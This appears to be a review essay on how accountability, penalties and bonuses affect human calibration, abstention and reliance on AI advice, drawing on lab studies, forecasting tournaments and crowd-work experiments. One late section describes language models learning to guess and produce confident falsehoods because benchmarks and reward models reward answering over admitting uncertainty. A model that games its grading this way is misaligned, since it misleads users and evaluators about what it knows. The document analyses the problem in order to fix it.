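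The study is too small to establish that accountability does harm. It had about 21 students in each group, and the effect on the weakest students is based on perhaps a dozen people. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.01 for the effect on estimated scores, but its test statistic implies about 0.02. Still, the estimates moved toward more overconfidence, and a large reduction would have been hard to miss.

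Ehrlinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sedikides and colleagues (2002) in which accountability made people's evaluations of their own performance less flattering and more accurate. Those participants expected to explain and defend their self-evaluations, whereas the law-test students expected questions about their answers. This difference may matter a lot, because someone asked "Why did you choose B?" might only argue for B, while someone asked "Why do you think you got eight right?" might look for the two she got wrong. By that reasoning, an employer who wants better confidence judgments should ask the evaluator to defend her 90% confidence as well as her verdict. The comparison is only suggestive, because none of these experiments varied only the question.

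### Too little effort or too little information

Accountability can make people work harder, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, an accounting dissertation that won a prize in 1993, Kennedy used this point to predict which errors accountability would fix. "Strategic" biases arise because people trade accuracy against effort, so accountability can reduce them by giving people a reason to try harder. "Data-related" biases arise from how people use the information in front of them or in their memory, so extra effort does little to reduce them.

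Kennedy tested one bias of each kind, recency and the curse of knowledge. Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence one saw last, which people can correct by reviewing the earlier evidence. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when trying to judge as a less informed person would. An evaluator who has read the answer key may have this difficulty when she estimates how easily an ordinary user would notice a model's mistake.

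Kennedy found that accountability eliminated recency (giving too much weight to the latest evidence) among MBA students. Professional auditors showed no recency even when they were not held accountable. Kennedy suggested that their jobs may have taught them to expect questions. Both groups showed the curse of knowledge (difficulty ignoring what they already knew), whether or not they were held accountable.

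Professional habits sometimes leave room for accountability to improve judgment. The research project Accountable Governance describes an experiment in which regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved recall and prevented recency bias among the regulators.

Kennedy's distinction fits Tetlock and Kim's results fairly well. All their participants saw the same 16 answers, so those warned early did better because they made better use of that evidence. Effort in forming an impression seems to have mattered more than effort in making the predictions.

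The quiz by Arkes and colleagues looks like a worse fit, because a student who doesn't know a fact can't produce it by concentrating. But she may be able to notice that she is guessing. If she answers wrongly because she lacks information but reports 90% confidence because she is careless, an audience could make her confidence more accurate without improving her answers. This works only if she can tell when she is guessing, and fluent text can keep an evaluator from noticing the difference between knowing and guessing.

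Ehrlinger and colleagues predicted that the interview would not cure the law-test students' overconfidence, and Kennedy's framework predicts the same. The framework does not predict that their confidence would rise, and it does not cover people who change a number to please or impress an audience.

### Whether to judge the process or the outcome

Most laboratory comparisons have favoured process accountability, according to Sluga. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on the choice managers face, reviews the same case for process accountability but also points to blind spots in the research. When the prescribed process is wrong for the task, however, people who answer for outcomes do better because they are free to abandon it. Process accountability may also hinder creative work. Sluga cites experiments by Eskenazi in which it reduced performance, compared with no accountability,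 on word puzzles that people often solve through sudden insight. That could matter for anyone whose job is to think of unusual ways to make an AI system misbehave.

Tetlock and Mellers give the arguments for each approach in a chapter on intelligence analysts. Defenders of process accountability say it is unfair to blame analysts for events they could not have foreseen. Outcome measures are also easy to corrupt. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and payments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. An analyst could similarly improve her accuracy score by choosing easier questions.

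Defenders of outcome accountability reply that people can end up following process rules by rote, and that analysts may put their effort into convincing superiors of their rigour instead of understanding the world. Rewarding results also protects dissenters who break with accepted practice and turn out to be right.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Laboratory studies usually last a single session and use problems whose answers the experimenter already knows. Chang and colleagues (2017) instead tested accountability in a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise their forecasts until each question closed.

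The researchers gave all the volunteers the same training, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy or an equal mix of the two. The accuracy group received Brier scores as questions closed, about three times a month. The process group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of that score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading linked news stories. Trained forecasters from another part of the tournament supplied the other half by rating how useful the volunteers' written explanations were.

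Chang and colleagues also had a comparison group with no accountability, but they recruited it separately and gave it neither the training nor any feedback. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster who always said 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.50.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to update |
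|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Outcome and process | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | Not measured |

The outcome group's average forecast was clearly better than the process group's, and its lead grew during the season. Among individuals, the gap was smaller, and the outcome group was slightly ahead on Brier scores but not on average absolute error. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, though the researchers had expected process accountability to help at first. Their accuracy diverged on later questions. People who were accountable for both process and outcome were individually about as accurate as those who were accountable for outcome alone.

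The large gap between accountable and unaccountable forecasters is hard to interpret because the unaccountable forecasters came from a different pool of people and never received feedback. Either difference could account for much of the gap. Training does not seem to explain it, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, about the same as trained ones.

Feedback also complicates the main comparison. The process group could see how each question turned out but received no detailed Brier scores until the season was over, while the other two groups learned throughout the year how accurate they had been. Camerer and Hogarth doubted that incentives could achieve much without feedback. In this experiment, the groups that received accuracy scores during the season did better whether or not they were also accountable for their process, so the scores may have helped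 more than the accountability did.

Chang and colleagues based the process score on habits that accurate forecasters had shown in the past, but forecasters can pay attention to a habit without having the judgment behind it. In every group, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to report using them, was the least accurate of the three. The researchers acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have changed the result.

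Process accountability produced more persuasive explanations. Readers updated their own forecasts 106 times per thousand readings of the process group's explanations, compared with 82 for the outcome group's. About 85% of updates improved the reader's forecast, and the average improvement did not depend on the writer's group. The process group's explanations therefore led to about 90 improved forecasts per thousand readings, compared with 70 for the outcome group's, but also to slightly more harmful updates, roughly 16 compared with 12. The combined group came close to the best result on both accuracy and persuasion, which makes combined accountability an attractive choice for teams whose members learn from each other.

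Chang and colleagues did not report calibration and resolution separately, so their results show that forecasters held accountable for outcomes gave better probabilities, but not that they were less overconfident. The tournament also differs from an evaluator's work because world events eventually settled every question, whereas an employer who wants to score an evaluator's verdicts must first find trustworthy answers.

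### Attempts to repeat the findings

Sluga describes independent replications as "virtually nonexistent" in research on process and outcome accountability. He tried to replicate an experiment by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in which people learned to predict a product's popularity from features such as its colour and shape. In the original experiment, people held accountable for their process predicted popularity more accurately than those held accountable for outcomes, as long as each feature contributed separately to popularity.

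Sluga found an effect in the same direction but about half as large, with much weaker statistical evidence. He also added a measure of confidence and found that calibration was similar under both kinds of accountability. So even if answering for the process made predictions more accurate, it did not noticeably help people judge how accurate they were.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reported the null result in its title.

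The evidence that people defend past decisions under pressure has weakened. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people invested less additional money in a failing project when they had to answer for their decision process, and more when they had to answer for the outcome. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find these effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. *FORRT's Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed.

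In 1976 Staw reported that people invest more in a failing project if they chose it themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partly supported this result, although an earlier attempt to replicate it had failed. Neither Staw's study nor the 2025 replication tested accountability directly, but both bear on how strongly people defend a position they have taken.

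A failure to replicate one experiment on investments makes the older calibration results less secure, although it does not refute another experiment on personality judgments. The older results come from the same small literature, and successful experiments have always been easier to publish than unsuccessful ones. If true effects are about half as large as originally reported, a new experiment would need roughly four times as many participants to detect them equally reliably. Study 5 by Ehrlinger and colleagues had 42 students, far too few for that. Tetlock and Kim's experiment remains the best evidence that accountability can improve calibration, but it would be unwise to build a review process on it without testing the process first.

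Accountability is also harder to replicate than a payment, because researchers write their own instructions for making people feel accountable, and participants may react to the experimenter's tone or position. Patil and colleagues argue that changing one or two words can have large effects, because people infer from the wording whether the audience trusts them. If they are right, an evaluator could respond differently when a curious colleague says "explain your reasoning" than when a suspicious manager does, even though both requests count as process accountability.

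## Experiments on abstention

Most of the experiments so far made people answer every question. In many jobs an evaluator can skip an item or pass it to a colleague, and her pay can affect how often she does so. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and a skip earns nothing. If her chance of being right is p, answering earns her p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when:

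p > c/(1 + c)

The threshold for answering is 50% if the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, 75% if it is three times the reward and 90% if it is nine times the reward. An employer who wants answers only from people who are more than t sure can set the penalty at t/(1 − t) times the reward. Test designers have made such calculations for decades. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) worked out the best strategy for test takers under six scoring procedures.

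The evaluator doesn't know her true chance of being right, so she decides whether to answer by comparing how sure she feels with the threshold. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a mistake loses 3, which raises the threshold to 75%. The penalty doesn't change how sure she feels. If she feels 80% sure of verdicts that are right 65% of the time, she still answers, expecting to gain 0.80 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.20 points per item, but she actually averages 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.40.

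An employer who knew about the error could raise the penalty further, but no single penalty would suit both the evaluator and a well-calibrated colleague. If the evaluator's confidence is always 15 points too high, she should answer only when she feels more than 90% sure, which requires a penalty of 9. With that penalty, the colleague would skip every item between 75% and 90% confidence, even though all of them were worth answering.

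### Withholding answers from memory

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people decide which answers to give. In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some wrote their own answers, and others chose from five options. They first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and state their confidence, with no money at stake. They then retook the test and could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost one shekel or ten, depending on the group.

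| Test | Penalty | Right when answering everything | Right, as a share of answers given | Right, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 1 | 47% | 76% | 38% |
| Own answers | 10 | 47% | 88% | 39% |
| Five options | 1 | 64% | 84% | 47% |
| Five options | 10 | 64% | 91% | 44% |

The third column combines the two penalty groups. The students who faced the large penalty happened to know more answers already, which hides some of the reduction in correct answers it caused. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty raised the accuracy of the answers given from 81% to 89% and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%. Only about 1% of answers changed between the two rounds, so the students became more accurate almost entirely by leaving out wrong answers.

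Koriat and Goldsmith used a simulation to explain why, as the confidence threshold for answering rises, further gains in accuracy require giving up more correct answers. In a simple version, a person's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If she answers only when her confidence is above a threshold t, (1 + t)/2 of her answers are right, and she answers (1 − t²)/2 of all questions correctly. Raising the threshold from zero to 50% increases her accuracy by 25 percentage points and reduces the share of all questions she answers correctly by 12.5 points. Raising it from 50% to 90% increases her accuracy by only 20 points and reduces that share by 28.

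The researchers estimated each student's threshold by finding the confidence level that best separated the answers given from those withheld. The average was 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large one, while the most profitable thresholds were 50% and 91%. Students therefore raised their thresholds when the penalty was larger, but not by enough. The rules may be partly responsible, because nobody had to pay any losses. With the large penalty, students gave roughly 25 right answers and two or three wrong ones, so the average student ended with a total near zero. A student who suspected her total was already negative had nothing to lose by answering more questions.

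These students were only about three points overconfident, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. To see what happens when confidence separates them poorly, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 other students 90 questions, with a penalty of one shekel. A third of the questions were deceptive, meaning they tend to make people fairly confident in a wrong answer. For example, many people confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

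| Questions | Right when answering everything | Right, as a share of answers given | Right, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28% | 75% | 22% |
| Deceptive | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Mixture of ordinary and very hard | 11% | 63% | 9% |

The option to skip hardly helped on deceptive questions. Students needed to get half of their answers right to break even, but got only about a fifth right. They did far better on a mixture of ordinary and very hard questions that was equally hard overall, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. The difference was in resolution, with a gamma of 0.90 on ordinary questions and 0.26 on deceptive ones. Students required about the same level of confidence to answer either kind, presumably because they couldn't tell which questions were deceptive.

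Polished mistakes in a model's output may mislead an evaluator in the same way. She might approve them and skip correct answers that are clumsily written. A larger penalty would then reduce her correct verdicts without removing many wrong ones.

People can also make an answer more likely to be correct by making it vaguer. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their theory to cover this choice, and their preliminary results suggested that people weigh accuracy against detail in a similar way. An evaluator who can't find the faulty line in a proof might still be able to report that the second half contains an error. A form that offers only "correct", "incorrect" and "skip" wouldn't capture that information.

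### Penalties for guessing in exams

Exam boards have often used much smaller penalties. Under formula scoring, a student who guesses at random gets the same score on average as one who leaves the item blank. With five options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of a point, since 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0. Formula scoring is meant to reduce the random error that guessing adds to scores.

The difficulty arises when students have partial knowledge. A student who can rule out two of the five options has a one in three chance of guessing right, so guessing gains a sixth of a point on average. But formula scoring typically comes with instructions not to guess, as Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) note in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. A student who follows those instructions on 30 such items will score about five points lower than an equally knowledgeable classmate who guesses. If one group of students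 is more cautious on average than another, the penalty will also create a gap between the groups' scores, even if they know the same amount.

Some of this caution has little to do with the odds. The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes a friend of the writer who had a moral objection to guessing on fifty-fifty questions. The writer calculated that guessing on thirty of them carried only about a 2% chance of losing points overall. The friend later guessed freely on a test with no penalty. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the idea that people dislike losing points more than they like gaining them.

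The wording of the rule can matter too. An exam board could give one point for a right answer, nothing for a blank and deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. Or it could give 1.25 points for a right answer, a quarter of a point for a blank and nothing for a wrong answer. The threshold for answering is 20% in both cases, because the second scheme adds a quarter of a point to every outcome. Prospect theory predicts that people take more chances when they see the outcomes as losses than when they see them as gains. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, from Yoella Bereby-Meyer's laboratory, tested this prediction in three experiments. Participants imagined taking a test and stated how certain they would need to be before answering, and the results agreed with the theory. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than real exams, but they suggest that two tests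 with the same threshold could produce different amounts of skipping.

In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel argue against penalties for wrong answers. They endorse number-right scoring, in which students get a point for each right answer and lose nothing for a wrong one. Everyone should then answer every question, so scores depend less on attitudes to risk or on how well students judge their own uncertainty. This is a good argument for using number-right scoring in exams, whose main purpose is to compare students. But an employer who is going to act on an evaluator's verdicts can't distinguish a guess from a considered verdict, whereas if the evaluator leaves a blank, the employer knows to ask someone else.

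### Paying people to say "don't know"

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions about politics. Some respondents may believe what they say, and others may just be expressing support for their party. To separate the two, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that paid people small amounts for correct answers and for "don't know" responses. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers.

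Paying for correct answers and paying for "don't know" discourage partisan cheering in different ways. For example, a respondent might think the answer that flatters her party has a 30% chance of being right and a less welcome one has a 40% chance. Without payment, she loses nothing by giving the flattering answer. If a correct answer earns a dollar, the flattering answer earns her 10 cents less on average than her best guess. If she can also earn 50 cents for "don't know", the flattering answer earns her 20 cents less on average than "don't know", and she no longer has to choose between a flattering guess and an embarrassing one.

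Bullock and colleagues concluded that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know. This is more encouraging than the studies in which cash prizes failed to improve self-assessment among gun owners and students. But Bullock's respondents had an easier task, because they only had to notice that they were unsure and be willing to admit it, not state a probability or estimate a score.

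The smaller gap doesn't prove that all the missing answers were insincere. Someone who honestly leans towards her party's answer, but is only 45% sure of it, should also take the 50 cents. Paying for "don't know" therefore removes weakly held beliefs from the results along with cheering. Political scientists still disagree about how much of the partisan gap is insincere.

Permission to admit ignorance may matter more than the size of the payment. Bullock told Northwestern IPR, in *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, that with even slight encouragement to say "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses". An evaluator who thinks skipping looks lazy may guess even when guessing loses her money, so an employer could try encouraging "I don't know" answers before designing a bonus.

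### Double or nothing for crowd workers

Companies that hire people online to label data often pay for each completed item, so workers have a reason to answer even when they have no idea. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a bonus that makes skipping an item the better choice when a worker's confidence is below a chosen threshold. The employer hides some gold items, which have trusted answers, among the ordinary ones. For example, with three gold items and a 50% threshold, the bonus could start at 10 cents and double with every right answer on a gold item, up to 80 cents. Skipping a gold item leaves the bonus unchanged, and answering one wrong reduces it to zero.

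Answering a gold item multiplies a worker's expected bonus by 2p, where p is her chance of being right, so she gains by answering only if p is above 50%. To set the threshold at T instead, a right answer must multiply the bonus by 1/T, so that answering multiplies the expected bonus by p/T. Workers don't know which items are gold, so they should apply the same threshold to every item.

Wiping out the whole bonus for one mistake sounds harsh, but Shah and Zhou proved that it follows from a much milder requirement. They assume that a worker whose attempted gold answers are all wrong should get the minimum, which is zero here. Take two gold items, and suppose a worker gets the first one wrong. If she skips the second, all her attempted answers are wrong, so she gets nothing. A worker exactly at the threshold has to be indifferent between skipping the second item and answering it, so:

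T × (pay if the second is right) + (1 − T) × (pay if the second is wrong) = 0

Neither payment can be negative, so both must be zero. She gets nothing even if she answers the second item correctly. The same argument extends to any number of gold items, so this is the only payment rule that satisfies the requirement and rewards skipping at the right threshold.

The scheme also pays very little to people who don't try. Under double or nothing, someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no items or skips everything would average 10 cents. They would average 40 cents under a simpler rule with the same 50% threshold, which gives a third of the 80 cents for each right gold answer and a sixth for each skip. But double or nothing is riskier for careful workers. Someone who is right 90% of the time and answers all three gold items has a 27% chance of getting no bonus.

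That risk can shift the threshold. If a worker's satisfaction rises with the square root of her pay, doubling the bonus makes her only about 1.41 times as happy, and she should skip unless she is more than 71% sure. Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers complete many small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon average out. They also extend the scheme to workers who don't maximise average pay, though the employer would then need to know how those workers value money.

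Overconfidence is harder to deal with. Suppose a worker feels 70% sure of an answer that has a 40% chance of being right. She thinks answering will multiply her expected bonus by 1.4, but the true factor is 0.8. If the bonus falls to zero, she learns that she got at least one gold item wrong, but she can't tell which from the payment alone.

Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with nine tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers got a fixed amount per right answer, 35 were paid double or nothing and could skip questions, and 35 used a version that let them choose among several confidence levels. Workers who could skip or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost.

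People who skip hard items should make fewer errors on the items they attempt, so the combined labels are a better test. Shah and Zhou took majority votes among groups of three to eleven workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the votes were more accurate when workers could skip, and in many they had at most half as many errors.

The experiment changed the form and the payment together. No group had the "I'm not sure" button with ordinary pay, so the button might have caused most of the improvement. Shah and Zhou didn't expect workers to understand the payments fully after a few tasks, and thought moderate changes in the amounts would make little difference. They argue that the exact incentives would matter more once workers had time to look for ways to exploit them.

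### Grading and guessing in language models

Most benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare language models, use the number-right scoring that Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommended for students. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a large part of why models produce confident falsehoods. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, the penalty c and the confidence threshold for answering are both zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

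In a hypothetical 1,000-question test, two models answer the same 700 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 300, while the second guesses and gets 60 of them right. The second model gives 240 false answers but ranks higher, with a score of 760 to 700. If each false answer lost 3 points, it would score only 40. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading scale "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing a false claim.

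Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers originate in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and persist because of how models are graded. They prove that pretraining tends to produce errors even if the text contains none, because some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but developers who want high benchmark scores have little reason to reward that.

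*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding a sentence to existing benchmarks that tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and states the penalty for mistakes. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), as in the formula for human evaluators, so a 75% target needs a penalty of 3 (the paper mistakenly gives 2). The paper recommends stating the target in the instructions because a hidden penalty would favour whichever model happened to be cautious to the right degree. With stated targets, a single model could do best at every target by adjusting how often it answers. Researchers could then check whether its error rate falls as the target rises.

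The arithmetic strongly supports changing the grading, but how much of the problem this would solve is less certain, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them. They also acknowledge that a scale of right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious a mistake is, and that models can express doubt in other ways, such as by leaving out a dubious detail.

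*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes an alternative to the grading account, based on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false answers on every possible input. On that account, the realistic goal would be to manage and disclose errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid false answers by looking up a fixed list of facts, using a calculator for sums and otherwise saying "I don't know". That system would be of little use as a general assistant, but it shows that a model that is allowed to abstain need not make things up.

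The other alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs people prefer. If raters prefer agreeable or confident answers, training will encourage such answers however benchmarks are scored. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading and extends it to reward models, which learn to predict those preferences. A reward model that favours long, confident answers pushes the language model towards detailed fabrication, and the paper warns that using another language model as the judge makes this worse. On this view, a benchmark penalty would correct only one of several incentives to guess.

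A penalty could still help a model more than it helps a person taking a single test. The students in Haifa could only adjust which answers they withheld, because nobody told them between rounds which were right. A developer who builds the penalty into training can reward or penalise a model on thousands of answers, so the model has a chance to learn when its confidence is misleading. This would work only if the developer can grade the answers reliably.

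*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that a model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain. Its design was much like Koriat and Goldsmith's. GPT-4o first had to answer four-option questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers derived its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then gave it 1,000 questions with an option to abstain. It abstained more often when its confidence was low, although they had given it no threshold, and confidence predicted whether it would abstain better than the other measures they tried. GPT-4o is an old model as of late 2026, so newer ones may behave differently. The test also can't show whether GPT-4o's threshold was sensible, because that depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and the researchers didn't state one.

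## Experiments with judges who have AI assistance

An evaluator who doubts her own verdict can skip the item or, if she has an AI assistant, accept its answer. Accepting takes a second or two, and her employer may pay as much for it as for a verdict she worked out herself. Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when one's own judgment would have been better. It can be a sensible response to the pay, though it can look like laziness or misplaced trust.

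### When it pays to defer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice with a simple model. The AI's answer is right with probability P_AI, and the answer she would work out herself is right with probability P_H. A right answer earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out takes effort that she values at λ. If she wants the highest expected payoff, she should accept the AI's answer when:

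P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is her stake, the difference between what she gets for being right and for being wrong. Suppose she earns 6 pence for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and counts the effort of working out the answer herself as a loss of 1 penny. Then λ/(γ + β) is one sixth, so she should defer unless she is at least about 17 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI. If she would be right 80% of the time and the AI 65%, accepting its answer earns her 3.9 pence on average, while working it out earns her 4.8 pence, or 3.8 after subtracting the penny for effort.

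She can over-rely in this way even if she knows both probabilities exactly, so better calibration would not stop her. Her over-reliance is a problem because a wrong verdict may cost her employer far more than the 6 pence it costs her. If it cost her 60 pence, saving the same effort would justify deferring only when her advantage was less than two points.

An evaluator deciding whether to take an AI's advice has to estimate her own chance of being right, which is a confidence judgment. With a large stake, an evaluator who feels 90% sure but is right 70% of the time will reject advice that is right 80% of the time. Overconfident evaluators therefore tend to rely too little on AI. According to Koch's review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that, among 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence tended to ignore advice they should have taken.

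*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto et al., 2025) found a similar link between confidence and deference. The researchers asked 121 people to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall after reading a short summary of a call with its managers. Participants then saw an AI prediction and could change their minds. When the AI contradicted them, they switched 42% of the time if their confidence was below the median and 23% of the time if it was above. The less confident participants switched 40% of the time even when they had been told the AI was only 51% accurate. Participants chose their own confidence levels, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

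To offset the cost of effort, Holstein and colleagues propose an extra bonus, θ, for people who work out an answer themselves and get it right. She should now accept the AI's answer when:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The distortion disappears when θ equals λ/P_H. Someone who is right half the time and would give up a penny to avoid the effort needs a bonus of 2 pence. A larger bonus makes her work alone too often. Suppose she gets 3 pence for any right answer and another 3 pence if she worked it out herself. Working alone then earns her 2 pence on average, after subtracting a penny for the effort, while accepting an answer that has a 65% chance of being right earns her 1.95 pence. She will work alone, although her answer is 15 percentage points less likely to be right.

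### A bonus for working alone

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, the workers saw the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the label or choose a category themselves on a second screen, which no longer showed the label. Because of the time limit, spending longer on one photograph left less time for the rest.

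The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of three payment schemes. The flat bonus applied to every photograph, and the targeted bonus applied only to those on which the AI's confidence was below 50%. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme.

| | Ordinary pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p where offered |
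| Accepted the AI's label outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then entered the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's label outright, but accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that people could collect the bonus by clicking "solve" and entering the label they had just seen. Some participants said they did this when they already agreed with the AI. The fourth row of the table includes these cases, so it overstates how many people copied an answer without thinking. This workaround also makes outright acceptance a poor measure of reliance when a bonus depends on which button people press.

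The clearest sign of copying comes from the ten photographs that the AI got right and people usually find hard. The flat bonus cut outright acceptance of the AI's answers on these from 73% to 30%, yet accuracy rose from 81% to 84%. People working without help would probably have done much worse, so many of the answers that participants gave as their own must have come from the AI.

The targeted bonus looks better on the ten photographs that the AI got wrong and people find easier. Accuracy on these was 57.3% with the bonus and 49.9% under ordinary pay. Over-reliance was only part of the problem under ordinary pay, because people accepted the AI's wrong label 22% of the time, which accounts for less than half of their mistakes.

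The paper's claim that the accuracy differences are statistically significant is doubtful. The overall difference between targeted and ordinary pay was 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that should produce a t-statistic of about 0.5, but the paper gives 5.0. The analysis gave more weight to people with more precise results, and it seems to have counted those weights as extra participants. The fall in outright acceptance was large enough to be significant either way.

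The targeted bonus also made the work slower and more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person under the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay and 17.0 under the flat bonus. An employer with a large backlog might reasonably prefer ordinary pay.

### Fact-checking with and without a bonus

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked online workers whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. This task is much closer to an evaluator's job of judging a language model's answers than sorting photographs is. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences, which gave the researchers trusted answers.

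They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual workers averaged 75.1% without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of unassisted workers was right 71.3% of the time. Using the AI's verdicts where it was confident and the workers' votes elsewhere raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

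The researchers then tested which parts of the AI's output would help people with the difficult sentences. They divided workers into ten separate groups of about 72 people. Three of the groups had these results:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 61% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73.3% |
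| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's overall accuracy on these sentences. People who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People who saw only quotations had to decide for themselves whether the quotations supported the sentence, and they could reach a different conclusion from the AI's.

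Showing two opposing AI arguments also avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was only 64.9%. That display had about twice as much text as any other, and some workers may have ignored it.

The researchers also offered some workers a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. Without AI help, average accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI help, accuracy was slightly lower when people could earn the bonus, whether they saw the quotations alone or the verdicts too. Workers who saw the verdicts still did much worse than unassisted workers when the AI was wrong, so the bonus did not eliminate over-reliance.

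The bonus slowed people down, so it probably increased effort. The one encouraging result was that unassisted workers judging sentences the AI had got wrong were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it. This is weak evidence that the bonus helped, because the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons.

The rules also rewarded people for rating as little as possible. A worker who is right 67% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting at least five out of six right. Over 25 ratings she needs at least 20 right, and her chance falls to about 12%. Raising her accuracy to 73% would increase her chance over 25 ratings to about 30%, still lower than the 36% she would have had by stopping after six without improving.

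A worker could also keep difficult sentences out of the calculation by marking them as not needing assessment, because the bonus rule ignored those ratings. Workers were paid for hour-long sessions and may not have thought of either tactic. But if an employer used the same rule for months, workers would have plenty of time to discover both.

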